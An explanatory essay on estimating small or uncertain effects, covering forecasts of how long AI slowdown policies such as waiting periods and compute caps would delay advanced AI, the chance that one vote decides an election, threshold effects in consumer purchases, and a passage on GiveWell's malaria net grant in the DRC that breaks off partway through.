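The pause that Greg Colbourn campaigns for is the most drastic of several proposals to delay advanced AI. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, announced a far smaller delay. Anthropic would start the main training of its next model at least six weeks late. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The group has tested other policies on the same forecast, and the longest estimated delay is about a year. A delay is useful only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe, and that effect is much harder to estimate.

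### How the forecast works

The forecast concerns four milestones:

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate nearly all white-collar work |
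| Superintelligence | AI is far better than the best humans at nearly everything |

The group's AI Futures Model measures progress in *effective compute*, which is the computing power (compute) used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A company that doubles its training compute and triples its software's efficiency has six times the effective compute.

Forecasters then have to estimate how much effective compute each milestone requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe two methods for the Automated Coder. The older one uses time horizons, the length of the tasks an AI can complete, which the testing organisation METR measures. Nobody knows how long a time horizon would be enough, so they now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the uplift, estimate how fast the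 remainder doubles, and extend that trend. For example, an uplift of 1.5 would become 5 after three doublings, because the remainder would grow from 0.5 to 4.

Once AI does useful research, each advance in AI helps produce the next. Better AI does more research and has better "research taste", meaning judgment about which experiments to run. The research makes software more efficient, which produces better AI. This loop is limited because each further improvement is harder to find and researchers need compute to test their ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the key question is whether progress would keep accelerating even if the amount of compute stayed fixed. If it did, the period of accelerating progress that followed would be an intelligence explosion.

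In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They ran their model with many combinations of assumptions and kept only the runs that matched this factor. The median date for an SAR in those runs was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters concluded that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The SAR forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so it can serve as a baseline for policies that would slow it.

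### Changing one input

An analyst tests a policy by changing one input, running the forecasting model again and comparing the dates. A waiting period makes AI research depend on older AI models. A cap on research compute leaves less compute for experiments, training and running AI researchers.

Amodei announced two policies. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects of all three measures. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the forecasting model from Lifland's group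 to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

The largest delay comes from the proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). From January 2027, companies could use at most 15% of their compute for capabilities research, which includes training stronger models, running experiments and generating data. The rest would go mainly to serving customers and to safety.

| Policy | Milestone delayed | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
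|---|---|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | SAR | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | TED-AI | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | SAR | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
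| 15% cap on capabilities compute | Intelligence explosion | about a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians of a wide range of possible outcomes. The estimates for waiting periods also assume generous conditions. For example, the 60- to 90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, while a real law might cover only large ones.

### Why a six-week pause gains so little

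While Anthropic's researchers wait to start pretraining, they can keep improving their software, and the training run will benefit from whatever they find. Only about 5% to 7% of the six weeks therefore remains as a delay in the forecast. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the true delay.

Research also continues during a waiting period, with the best model that has already completed its wait. The cost of a single wait is roughly

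length of the wait × (1 − pace with the old model ÷ pace with the new model)

Suppose the old model makes research 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 3 times as fast. A 14-day wait then delays research by 14 × (1 − 2.5/3), or a little over two days. If the new model made research ten times as fast as the old one does, the same wait would delay it by almost 13 days. Waiting periods therefore delay research most when each model is a large advance on the last, which is also when an intelligence explosion would be moving fastest.

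The waiting period in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) also lets a company keep training a model while it waits. Blocking training as well would leave the company with unused software improvements, which it could apply all at once when the wait ended.

The cap works differently because it reduces the resources for research every day. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, so a 15% cap would leave it with less than a quarter of what it had. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

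(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labor stayed the same, the cap would cut the pace of progress to about 52% of its former level. If AI did all the research and the cap reduced the number of AI researchers in the same proportion, the pace would fall to about 23%.

Growth in total compute partly offsets a cut in the share used for capability research, since 15% of a larger stock may soon exceed 64% of today's. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which AI would otherwise take 18 months to get from an Automated Coder to roughly TED-AI. Halving capability research's share delays that arrival by 4.1 months if total compute doubles every six months, but by 7.5 months if it doesn't grow.

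According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a cap on R&D compute slows AI progress immediately, while a waiting period before deployment slows it more in the long run. Elifland and romeo slightly prefer the cap, but would ideally combine the two.

### The last milestone moves furthest

Gould and Bostock's delays look longer than Lifland's because they apply to superintelligence, which comes last. With a 14-day wait, the delay is about 14 days for an SAR, 28 for TED-AI and 37 for superintelligence. The delay grows because more models have to wait before each later milestone arrives. The 60-day figures are consistent with this if the lower end of each of Lifland's ranges belongs to the shorter wait, which would make TED-AI about 3.5 months late and superintelligence just over 4 months late.

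Longer waits have diminishing returns. In Gould and Bostock's figures, each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days on average. Lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days adds 89 days of delay, or 1.9 days for each extra day of waiting. At that rate, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a wait of about six months, or longer if returns kept falling.

Gould and Bostock quote an earlier essay in which Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide about a sixth of the first year.

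### One assumption and 20 months

The baseline is much less certain than it may appear from the table. In *AI Takeoff*, the forum user ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures Model that splits research taste into two parts. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large one, which AI can learn fairly easily because large experiments provide feedback. The second is judging whether a better test score means a system is more useful, which is harder to measure and so harder to learn.

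If both kinds of judgment improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If the second kind improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, it arrives in February 2029. Changing this assumption moves the date by 20 months, more than any policy in the table does and about 20 times as much as a 14-day wait.

An error in the baseline date doesn't always cause an error in the estimated delay, because it can shift the model's runs with and without the policy by the same amount. If TED-AI came 20 months later in both runs, the delay would be unchanged. But the assumption that ronbodkin changed also affects how strongly better AI speeds up research, so the delay probably would change. The delay also depends on how much time is left before the milestone. A policy that halved the pace of progress from January 2027 onward would delay a milestone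 due in June 2027 by 5 months and one due in February 2029 by 25 months.

Compute policies can have very large effects in a model where AI research speeds itself up less. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model that rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI time horizons, so a time horizon that would have taken two years to reach would take four.

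The forecasts have also changed a great deal. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August he gave even odds of an SAR before 2029, and by November he expected one in 2027. Even the most aggressive version of the August forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the speedup that METR's estimate implied three months later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of this error but reached no firm conclusion. Keeping only the runs that match the new estimate updates the model without correcting whatever caused the error.

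METR's estimate is uncertain too. METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup factor from 1.3 to 3. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic also had good reason to give its faster researchers more compute, and that AI's share of the acceleration is therefore below 50%. If so, and if the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone sped it up by a factor of at most about 1.4 instead of 1.7. That would weaken the feedback loop in the forecast and strengthen the case for limiting compute.

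People who follow the same evidence closely still make different forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives it above 50%. If a policy helped only in that case, its expected value would be at least 2.5 times as high on Kokotajlo's estimate. That difference is fairly small compared with the uncertainty about what people would do with the extra time.

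### What a month of delay is worth

A month of delay is an intermediate result, like a 1% rise in the survival of young turtles. Its value depends on how much risk people remove during that month. In Ord's framework, the loss from the delay itself is very small compared with the whole future, so even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would outweigh it.

In one of its examples, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that humanity permanently loses control of AI at 75% if development proceeds at full speed and 40% if regulators demand convincing evidence of safety. Gan treats the 40% figure as the result of a 12-month pause just after the Automated Coder arrives, which gives a rough average of about 3 percentage points of risk removed per month. If every month of delay were equally useful, the six-week pretraining delay would remove 0.2 or 0.3 points, a four-week delay just under 3, and a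 one-year delay 35. Gan also considers a lower pair of figures, 25% and 10%, which give just over 1 point per month.

But some months of delay are more useful than others. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that pausing too early would stop progress when safety work has little effect, and might leave no time for a pause during the critical period. Researchers can learn more about dangerous systems by studying similar systems. The same source recommends limits that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn, since nobody knows when the critical period will begin. On the other hand, Cotton-Barratt's reasoning about early AI scenarios implies that an extra month is worth more when researchers have had little time to prepare.

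A delay can also shrink after the policy ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restrictions on training compute lead to unusually rapid progress later only if the restrictions end suddenly or companies get around them, and if progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been. Suppose a one-year restriction ends and companies immediately use the chips and software improvements they have accumulated. If they make up nine months of lost progress, the lasting delay is three months. The restriction may still have been useful if people spent the year on safety research.

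The best length of delay depends on how quickly safety improves. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarizes an argument by Nick Bostrom that very fast and very slow safety progress both favor launching superintelligence soon, while intermediate rates justify longer delays. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 30% today, and that 1% of people die in each year of waiting and so miss the benefits of superintelligence. Waiting another year is then worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the risk by more than about one percentage point.

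- If the risk falls by 90% each year, two years of waiting bring it to 0.3%, and a third is not worthwhile.
- If it halves each year, waiting is worthwhile for four years.
- If it falls by only 1% of its level each year, waiting is not worthwhile at all.

In this argument, Bostrom measures value by the life expectancy of people now alive. Without superintelligence, they will all die within decades. Superintelligence might greatly extend their lives, so launching it could raise their life expectancy even if the chance of extinction were as high as 97%. Someone who also counts future generations would wait much longer before launching it.

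### Lowering the risk without any delay

Companies might also reduce the risk by doing more safety research while AI advances at the same speed. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI company that, at full speed, uses 45% of its compute for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. In the model, compute doubles every six months and the dangerous period lasts 18 months.

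Following Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Gan separates the danger of using AI of a given capability from the danger of each advance. Going slower prolongs only the first. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A regulator allows the company to withdraw some of its services from customers and use the compute for safety. In the main calculation, the allowed loss is worth 11.5% of the services customers would have received during the dangerous period, or about two months' worth. If the compute were moved at a constant rate, the safety share would rise from 5% to 14.8% and the customers' share would fall to 35.2%. Doing more of the extra safety work early works better, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger for longer.

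With this early emphasis, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the probability at full speed is only 25%, it falls to 14%. The policy cuts the cumulative hazard by almost half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15. But the chance of survival nearly doubles in the first case, from 25% to 49%, and rises by only about 15% in relative terms in the second, from 75% to 86%.

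Under this policy, every AI milestone still arrives on its original date, so a ranking by months of delay would score it zero. In the model, however, it reduces risk by 24 percentage points, over two-thirds as much as the 12-month pause. Combining it with cuts to capability research reduces risk by less than one additional point for the same burden on customers.

The result depends heavily on how productive safety research is. Gan derived that productivity from the judgment that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, so if the judgment is too optimistic, the result is too. In the model, half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute, for example because companies learn by observing the systems they already run, and the other half has diminishing returns. Nearly tripling the safety share therefore speeds up learning by only about 36%.

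Several other assumptions favor the policy:

- Safety knowledge never becomes outdated as AI improves, though Gan relaxes this in a separate test.
- The danger ends when AI reaches the final milestone, perhaps because an AI still under human control can then help make its successors safe.
- A regulator can tell safety research from capability research and enforce the split.
- There is only one company. Rivals appear only as a deadline that prevents any milestone from slipping by more than 12 months.

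Gan also compares taking the compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. At the allocation above, taking it from research reduces the hazard by 25% more per unit, because slower research also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But it delays the better services that the research will bring customers. If the research compute can serve customers as soon as the research is finished, they lose less by giving up services now. Otherwise they lose little from the delay, and the compute should come from research. The better source switches from research to customers when customers' share of compute after the dangerous period rises above about 64%.

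The balance also depends on how much compute research already uses. In 2026, at least 73% of one leading company's compute spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts. Gan calculates that capability research would then be the cheaper source of compute, even if customers could use everything it released. The real choice may therefore be closer to a slowdown than the main example implies.

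### Pacing or stopping

Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. But he believes it would be dangerous for AI systems to design their successors without human intervention or understanding. The waiting period is meant to act as a "control rod" on that process, like the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He also wants testing to be compulsory and the government to be able to block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally.

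The AI Futures Project supports most of these measures but thinks they would gain far too little time. It does not expect anyone to learn how to make superintelligence safe within a year or two, so reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland therefore recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040.

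The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher about the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Anthropic's models would come before the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, and even that overstates the delay, because research would continue throughout.

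*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests several stricter rules that the United States could adopt alone. One would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for everything else. Another would allow them to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. For the long term, Lifland and colleagues prefer a ceiling on risk, for example 1% per month. Such a ceiling needs a time limit or a steady reduction, because a constant risk of 1% per month adds up to about 17% over 18 months and 70% over ten years.

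The effect of any American slowdown depends on how China responds. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones, or steal American software. Lifland and colleagues therefore expect slower American progress to slow China too. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and a cap delays it by a year. If China slows by six months as a result, the American lead shrinks to six months. If China doesn't slow at all, the lead disappears.

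Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead should be measured in AI compute, of which the US has about nine times as much as China, rather than in months. If a cap limited American companies to spending 15% of their compute on capabilities research while Chinese companies spent 64% of theirs, American companies together would still have roughly twice as much compute for that research as China. But Parrack also considers the case where China combines its compute and American companies keep theirs separate. If the American total were split equally among four companies, each would have about half as much research compute as China. The American advantage would shrink further if export controls failed and China could buy more advanced chips.

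An agreement that slowed both countries would avoid this problem, but it requires trust, which is harder to build during a race. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how soon an intelligence explosion might come, but Patel reports that both think the United States should stop antagonizing China if it expects to need a global treaty.

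## One vote in a national election: effects that come all at once

Each extra day of a waiting period delays advanced AI a little, whereas an extra vote in a national election almost always changes nothing and very occasionally changes who governs the country. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) puts the average American voter's chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election at 1 in 60 million. Voting can still be worth the effort, because the result affects about 300 million people.

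### Estimating the chance of a tie

Americans elect a president state by state, and the winner of a state usually takes all its electoral votes. One person's vote therefore decides the election only if neither candidate can win without that person's state and the state itself is tied. The chance is

P(state is necessary) × P(state is tied, if it is necessary)

Gelman and colleagues used polls from a week before the election to simulate the result thousands of times. The first factor is the share of simulations in which the state's electoral votes are necessary. For the second, they fitted a smooth curve to the winning margins in those simulations and read off its height at a margin of zero, so no simulation has to end in an exact tie.

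Pierre-Antoine Kremp repeated the calculation for 2016. New Hampshire was necessary in 4% of simulations and, when it was, had a 1-in-40,000 chance of a tie, so a vote there had a 1-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. California was necessary in 61%, but its chance of a tie was 1 in 4 billion, which made a vote's chance of deciding the election 1 in 7 billion. Gelman (2016) considers the figures near one in a million solid and those near one in a billion speculative.

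The voting system also affects these chances. Geruso and Spears find that extremely close results are very likely under the Electoral College, but would not be under any comparable popular vote.

A result that close would probably lead to a recount or a lawsuit, but Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, explains why this hardly changes the estimate. Suppose a candidate's chance of winning a disputed count rises steadily from 0% to 100% over a range of 1,000 votes. One vote anywhere in that range then adds only 0.1 percentage points to the candidate's chance, but the result is about 1,000 times as likely to fall in the range as on any single number.

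### What a vote was worth in 2008

Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, suggests a way to price the stakes. The federal government collects about $10,000 per citizen in taxes each year. If one candidate would spend this money 5% more efficiently, electing that candidate is worth $500 per citizen, or $150 billion for 300 million people, in one year alone. Barnett halves the benefit of breaking a tie, because the better candidate would have won half of all ties on the toss of a coin. The average vote in 2008 was then worth

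½ × $150 billion ÷ 60 million = $1,250

The average covers enormous differences between states. *Odds are 1 in 60M one vote can decide election* (Borenstein, 2008) and Lincoln Daily News (2008) list the study's estimates for individual states. The last column is calculated from those estimates using Barnett's assumptions.

| Place | Chance of deciding the election | Expected benefit of a vote |
|---|---|---|
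| New Mexico | 1 in 6.1 million | $12,300 |
| Nevada | 1 in 28.2 million | $2,700 |
| Alabama | 1 in 12.2 billion | $6 |
| Oklahoma | 1 in 20.5 billion | $4 |
| District of Columbia | 1 in 490 billion | $0.15 |

If voting takes an hour and the hour is worth $25, a vote is worthwhile when its chance of deciding the election is better than 1 in 3 billion. The chance is well above that in New Mexico but below it in Oklahoma. Oklahomans may still have good reasons to vote, since local races are on the same ballot and the national popular vote affects how much authority a president seems to have.

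The $1,250 benefit is spread across the whole country. The voter's own share is about four ten-thousandths of a cent, so a purely selfish person has no reason to vote on this basis. The figure also applies only if the voter knows which candidate is better. For someone who is only 60% likely to be right, the 40% chance of doing equal harm cuts the expected benefit to $250.

An error in the polls could matter as much. Gelman and colleagues reran their simulations with more support in every state for John McCain, who was behind. The average chance that one vote would decide the election rose to 1 in 12 million, which would make a vote worth $6,250.

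### Why some estimates are almost zero

The philosopher Jason Brennan supposed that a candidate's victory would be worth $33 billion and that each of 122 million voters had a 50.5% chance of supporting that candidate. Under these assumptions, the expected value of one vote was about $5 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰, which is effectively zero.

Brennan's method treats each vote as an independent toss of a slightly biased coin. The blog post *on the probability of being decisive* (2012) explains that, under such a formula, the chance of deciding an election falls slowly as the number of voters grows but very quickly as one candidate's lead grows. In 122 million tosses, luck would typically move the total by about 5,500 votes. An expected share of 50.5% is 611,000 votes above half, so a tie would require a deviation 110 times the typical size.

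The method wrongly treats the 50.5% as exact. Forecasts often miss by a percentage point or more, and one percent of 122 million is over a million votes. Ord points out that the method implies some events should not happen in the lifetime of the universe, yet they have already happened. In 1985, one more vote in a single district would have decided control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, where almost 2.5 million people voted.

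Ord derives a minimum for the chance without using polls in detail. He assumes only that the forecast of a candidate's vote share has a single peak. On the side of the 50% mark without the peak, results become more likely, or at least no less likely, as they approach a tie. The probability on that side is at least pᵤ, the underdog's chance of winning, and it covers n/2 possible results, where n is the number of other voters. A tie must be at least as likely as the average of those results:

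chance of a tie ≥ pᵤ ÷ (n/2) = 2pᵤ/n

Ord's formula gives a vote at least a 1-in-5-million chance of breaking a tie when there are a million other voters and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. Barnett raises this minimum to 1 in a million by assuming that at least half of all upsets are won by no more than ten percentage points. Of the 12 upsets in US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, 11 were that close. Gelman notes in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) that the chance of a tie in California is far below 1 in n, where n is the number of voters. Ord's formula also gives a very low minimum there, because the underdog has almost no chance of winning.

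Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, question whether the forecast of a candidate's vote share has a single peak. Polls might put a candidate at 52%, but if pollsters have missed a group of voters, the true figure is about 48%. Both results may then be more likely than a tie. Some polls in 2016 made this kind of error by including too few white voters without college degrees.

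How much two peaks weaken the case for voting depends on how wide the peaks are. With a million voters, equal odds on 48% and 52%, and a typical error of one percentage point around each, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 185,000. If the typical error is half a point, the chance drops to about 1 in 37 million. Few forecasters could honestly claim a typical error of only half a point, so in most close races two peaks probably weaken the case for voting only a little.

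### When a small chance equals the average effect

In a competitive election, doubling the number of voters roughly halves each person's chance of deciding it but doubles the number of people who benefit, so the expected benefit of a vote stays about the same. In 2008, about 131 million people voted, so $150 billion of benefit came to about $1,150 per vote, close to the $1,250 calculated from the average chance of deciding the election.

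The philosopher Alastair Norcross applies similar reasoning to eating chicken. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) quotes his argument in order to criticize it. Suppose that farms cut production only when another 10,000 people give up chicken, and that each of them would have eaten 25 birds a year. One person has a 1-in-10,000 chance of completing such a group, which would spare 250,000 birds a year. The expected effect is 250,000 ÷ 10,000, or 25 birds a year, the same number that person would have eaten.

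Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan make the same argument. In general, if every Tth purchase leads producers to make T more units, one purchase has an expected effect of T × 1/T, or one unit. This requires the jump in production to be as large as the gap between thresholds. It also requires the buyer to have no evidence about where total sales stand, so that every position between two thresholds is equally likely. Finally, it assumes that other people don't respond, although lower demand may reduce the price and lead some of them to eat more chicken.

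### Slack in the supply chain

Budolfson objects that buyers often do know roughly where sales stand. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbor to burn in a stove. If Richard sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next. The threshold argument implies that buying a shirt leads Richard to print about one more. But sales have never been close to 18,000, so one purchase almost certainly has no effect.

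A bell curve centered on 15,000, with a standard deviation of 500, fits Richard's record. The chance that the next purchase is number 18,001 is then about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect is 0.00000006 of a shirt. That figure is too low for the same reason as Brennan's, since it ignores the possibility of an unusual month. If there is a 1% chance that sales will land anywhere between 16,000 and 26,000, the expected effect rises to about 0.005 of a shirt. This is 80,000 times as much but still far below one, so Budolfson's conclusion holds.

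Budolfson argues that real markets work similarly. Shops sell expired meat for dog food, and ranchers choose the size of a herd mainly by their land, money and feed costs. This slack may absorb one shopper's decision before it affects a farm. He concludes that the decision's expected effect is closer to zero than to the average effect.

Slack alone does not show this. Suppose a shop always keeps 100 spare chickens but orders a crate of 20 after every 20 sales. One purchase in 20 still leads to an order of 20, so a shopper who doesn't know the running count has an expected effect of one chicken. The objection works when slack absorbs changes in sales without affecting orders and the buyer has good reason to think that plenty of slack remains. A 2020 blog post, *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, stresses that this takes detailed knowledge, enough to make people more confident that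 they are far from a threshold than the averages alone would.

Another reply, in *when is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), is that slack that removes one person's reason to act often removes a group's reason too. If 1,000 fans each buy one of Richard's shirts, sales will still probably fall well short of 18,000, so the group achieves no more than each member does. But this reply doesn't apply to larger groups. If 3,000 extra fans are expected to buy, total sales center on 18,000. The next purchase then has about a 1-in-1,250 chance of causing Richard to print 5,000 more shirts, so its expected effect is four shirts. The expected effect of a purchase can therefore be almost zero or four times the average, depending on how many other people buy.

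### Where a small push moves a proposal furthest

The chance that a proposal succeeds often follows an S-shaped curve. It barely rises while the proposal is hopeless, climbs steeply when the result is in doubt, and levels off once success is nearly certain.

Log-odds give a simple formula for such a curve. If p is the chance of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds L are the natural logarithm of the odds. The slope of the curve is

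dp/dL = p(1 − p)

The slope is 0.25 at a 50% chance and 0.0099 at a 1% chance, so the same small change in log-odds moves the 50% proposal's probability about 25 times as far. For example, raising the odds by a tenth turns 50% into 52.4% but 1% into 1.1%. Working on the 1% proposal makes sense if its success would be worth more than 25 times as much, or if its odds are much easier to change.

Now suppose that every $100,000 spent on the 1% proposal doubles its odds.

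| Total spent | Chance of success | Gain from the last $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | |
| $100,000 | 2% | 1 point |
| $300,000 | 7% | 4 points |
| $500,000 | 24% | 11 points |
| $700,000 | 56% | 17 points |
| $900,000 | 84% | 12 points |
| $1.1 million | 95% | 4 points |

The marginal return rises until the chance of success is near 50%, which economists call *increasing returns*, and then falls. A grant of $100,000 adds one percentage point and will almost certainly end in failure, so its failure is weak evidence that a large grant would fail. A grant of $700,000 adds 55 points for seven times the money. A foundation with $900,000 and nine such proposals would expect about 0.09 extra successes if it split the money equally, but 0.83 if it spent everything on one.

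These figures hold only if each doubling of the odds costs the same. If the first $100,000 pays for the most persuasive evidence and later doublings cost more, returns rise more slowly or may not rise at all. The foundation needs some reason to think a proposal is on the steep part of the curve, or that the foundation's money can move it there.

### Judging what a group can do

Derek Parfit's examples in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) show why people who act together may need to assess their joint effect. Rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform provide just enough weight to lift them out. If exactly four people come, each makes a difference of a hundred lives, because the lift would not rise if one of them were missing. If five come, none of them makes any difference, because the other four would be enough. Adding up the individual effects gives 400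 lives in the first case and none in the second, yet the group saves a hundred people both times.

Parfit also imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changes whether he dies. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act itself makes no difference.

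Joint effects also matter when deciding whether to begin. Suppose each of the four rescuers could instead save ten people elsewhere alone. Going to the platform is better for each rescuer only if there is more than a 10% chance that the other three will all come. If each of the others has an independent 40% chance of coming, the chance that all three do is 6.4%. All four then go elsewhere and save 40 people, though they could have saved 100 by agreeing to meet at the platform.

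Seven donors with $100,000 each face the same problem with the 1% proposal. A donor who thinks nobody else will give expects to add one point, while a donor who thinks the other six will give expects to add 17. Together they can add 55 points. If each signs a pledge that takes effect only when all seven have signed, they can decide based on the joint gain, and nobody risks making a small grant that achieves almost nothing.

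## A grant for malaria nets: what others would have done and what follows later

In May 2026 the charity evaluator GiveWell approved its largest grant ever, $276 million for insecticide-treated bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The Against Malaria Foundation will use the money to buy 92 million nets and deliver some of them. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) estimates that the grant will give people only 46 million more nets than they would have received anyway, and will prevent about 67,000 deaths. Household surveys can test part of this estimate, but what other funders would have done is mostly guesswork. Nobody knows how the survivors will affect population, economic growth and politics, though those effects could matter more than the deaths prevented.

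### From the price of a net to a death prevented

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a smaller grant. In August 2025 GiveWell recommended giving AMF $9.6 million to deliver nets in Ituri, a province in the northeast of the country. GiveWell (2026) made the estimate in these steps:

1. Protecting one child under five costs about $24, including both the nets and their delivery, so $9.6 million reaches 400,000 children.
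2. About 24% of these children would have slept under a net anyway. That leaves roughly 300,000 who would not.
3. A net gives about 1.5 years of protection, so the grant adds 450,000 years of protection.
4. Malaria would otherwise kill about 1.1% of the children each year, and nets prevent half of those deaths.
5. The grant therefore prevents 450,000 × 1.1% × 50%, or about 2,500 deaths, at $3,800 each.

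GiveWell then compares the result with a benchmark based on giving cash to poor households. Counting only the deaths prevented among young children, which are 63% of the benefits in the main calculation, the grant is 9 times as good as the benchmark. Adding deaths prevented among older people and the higher incomes of children who escape malaria raises the figure to about 14. GiveWell then raises it by 53% for further benefits, lowers it by 25% for doubts about how well the campaign will go, and lowers it by about 5% for the likely response of other funders, which gives a final figure of about 16.

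The death rate is the weakest input. GiveWell's middle range for it, 0.44% to 1.8%, would by itself put the result anywhere from 6 to 25 times the benchmark. The range for other funders' responses puts the result only between 15 and 16 times the benchmark.

GiveWell also checked whether past campaigns in the country saved lives. It compared nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one province had recently handed out nets. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"*, mortality was 16% lower among children born in the year after a campaign, close to the fall of at most about 14% that the model implied. The 95% confidence interval for these children runs from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so this figure alone could be due to chance. But GiveWell also tested all the groups of children born after a campaign together, and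 chance would produce results this strong only about 2% of the time if the nets had no effect.

The same survey helped show how quickly net use falls after a campaign. More than 80% of infants slept under a net just after a campaign, about 50% two years later, and about 20% after three years, according to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*. The new grant therefore includes about $54 million for a second round of nets in up to five provinces where malaria is especially common.

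### What other funders would have done

GiveWell calls it *funging* when a grant displaces money that somebody else would have spent on the same program, and *leverage* when a grant attracts such money. (MacAskill and colleagues use "leverage" for something else, the ease of progress at the present margin.) If q is the chance that another funder would have paid, and d is the value of that funder's next-best use of the money as a share of the program's value, funging multiplies the grant's impact by

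1 − q(1 − d)

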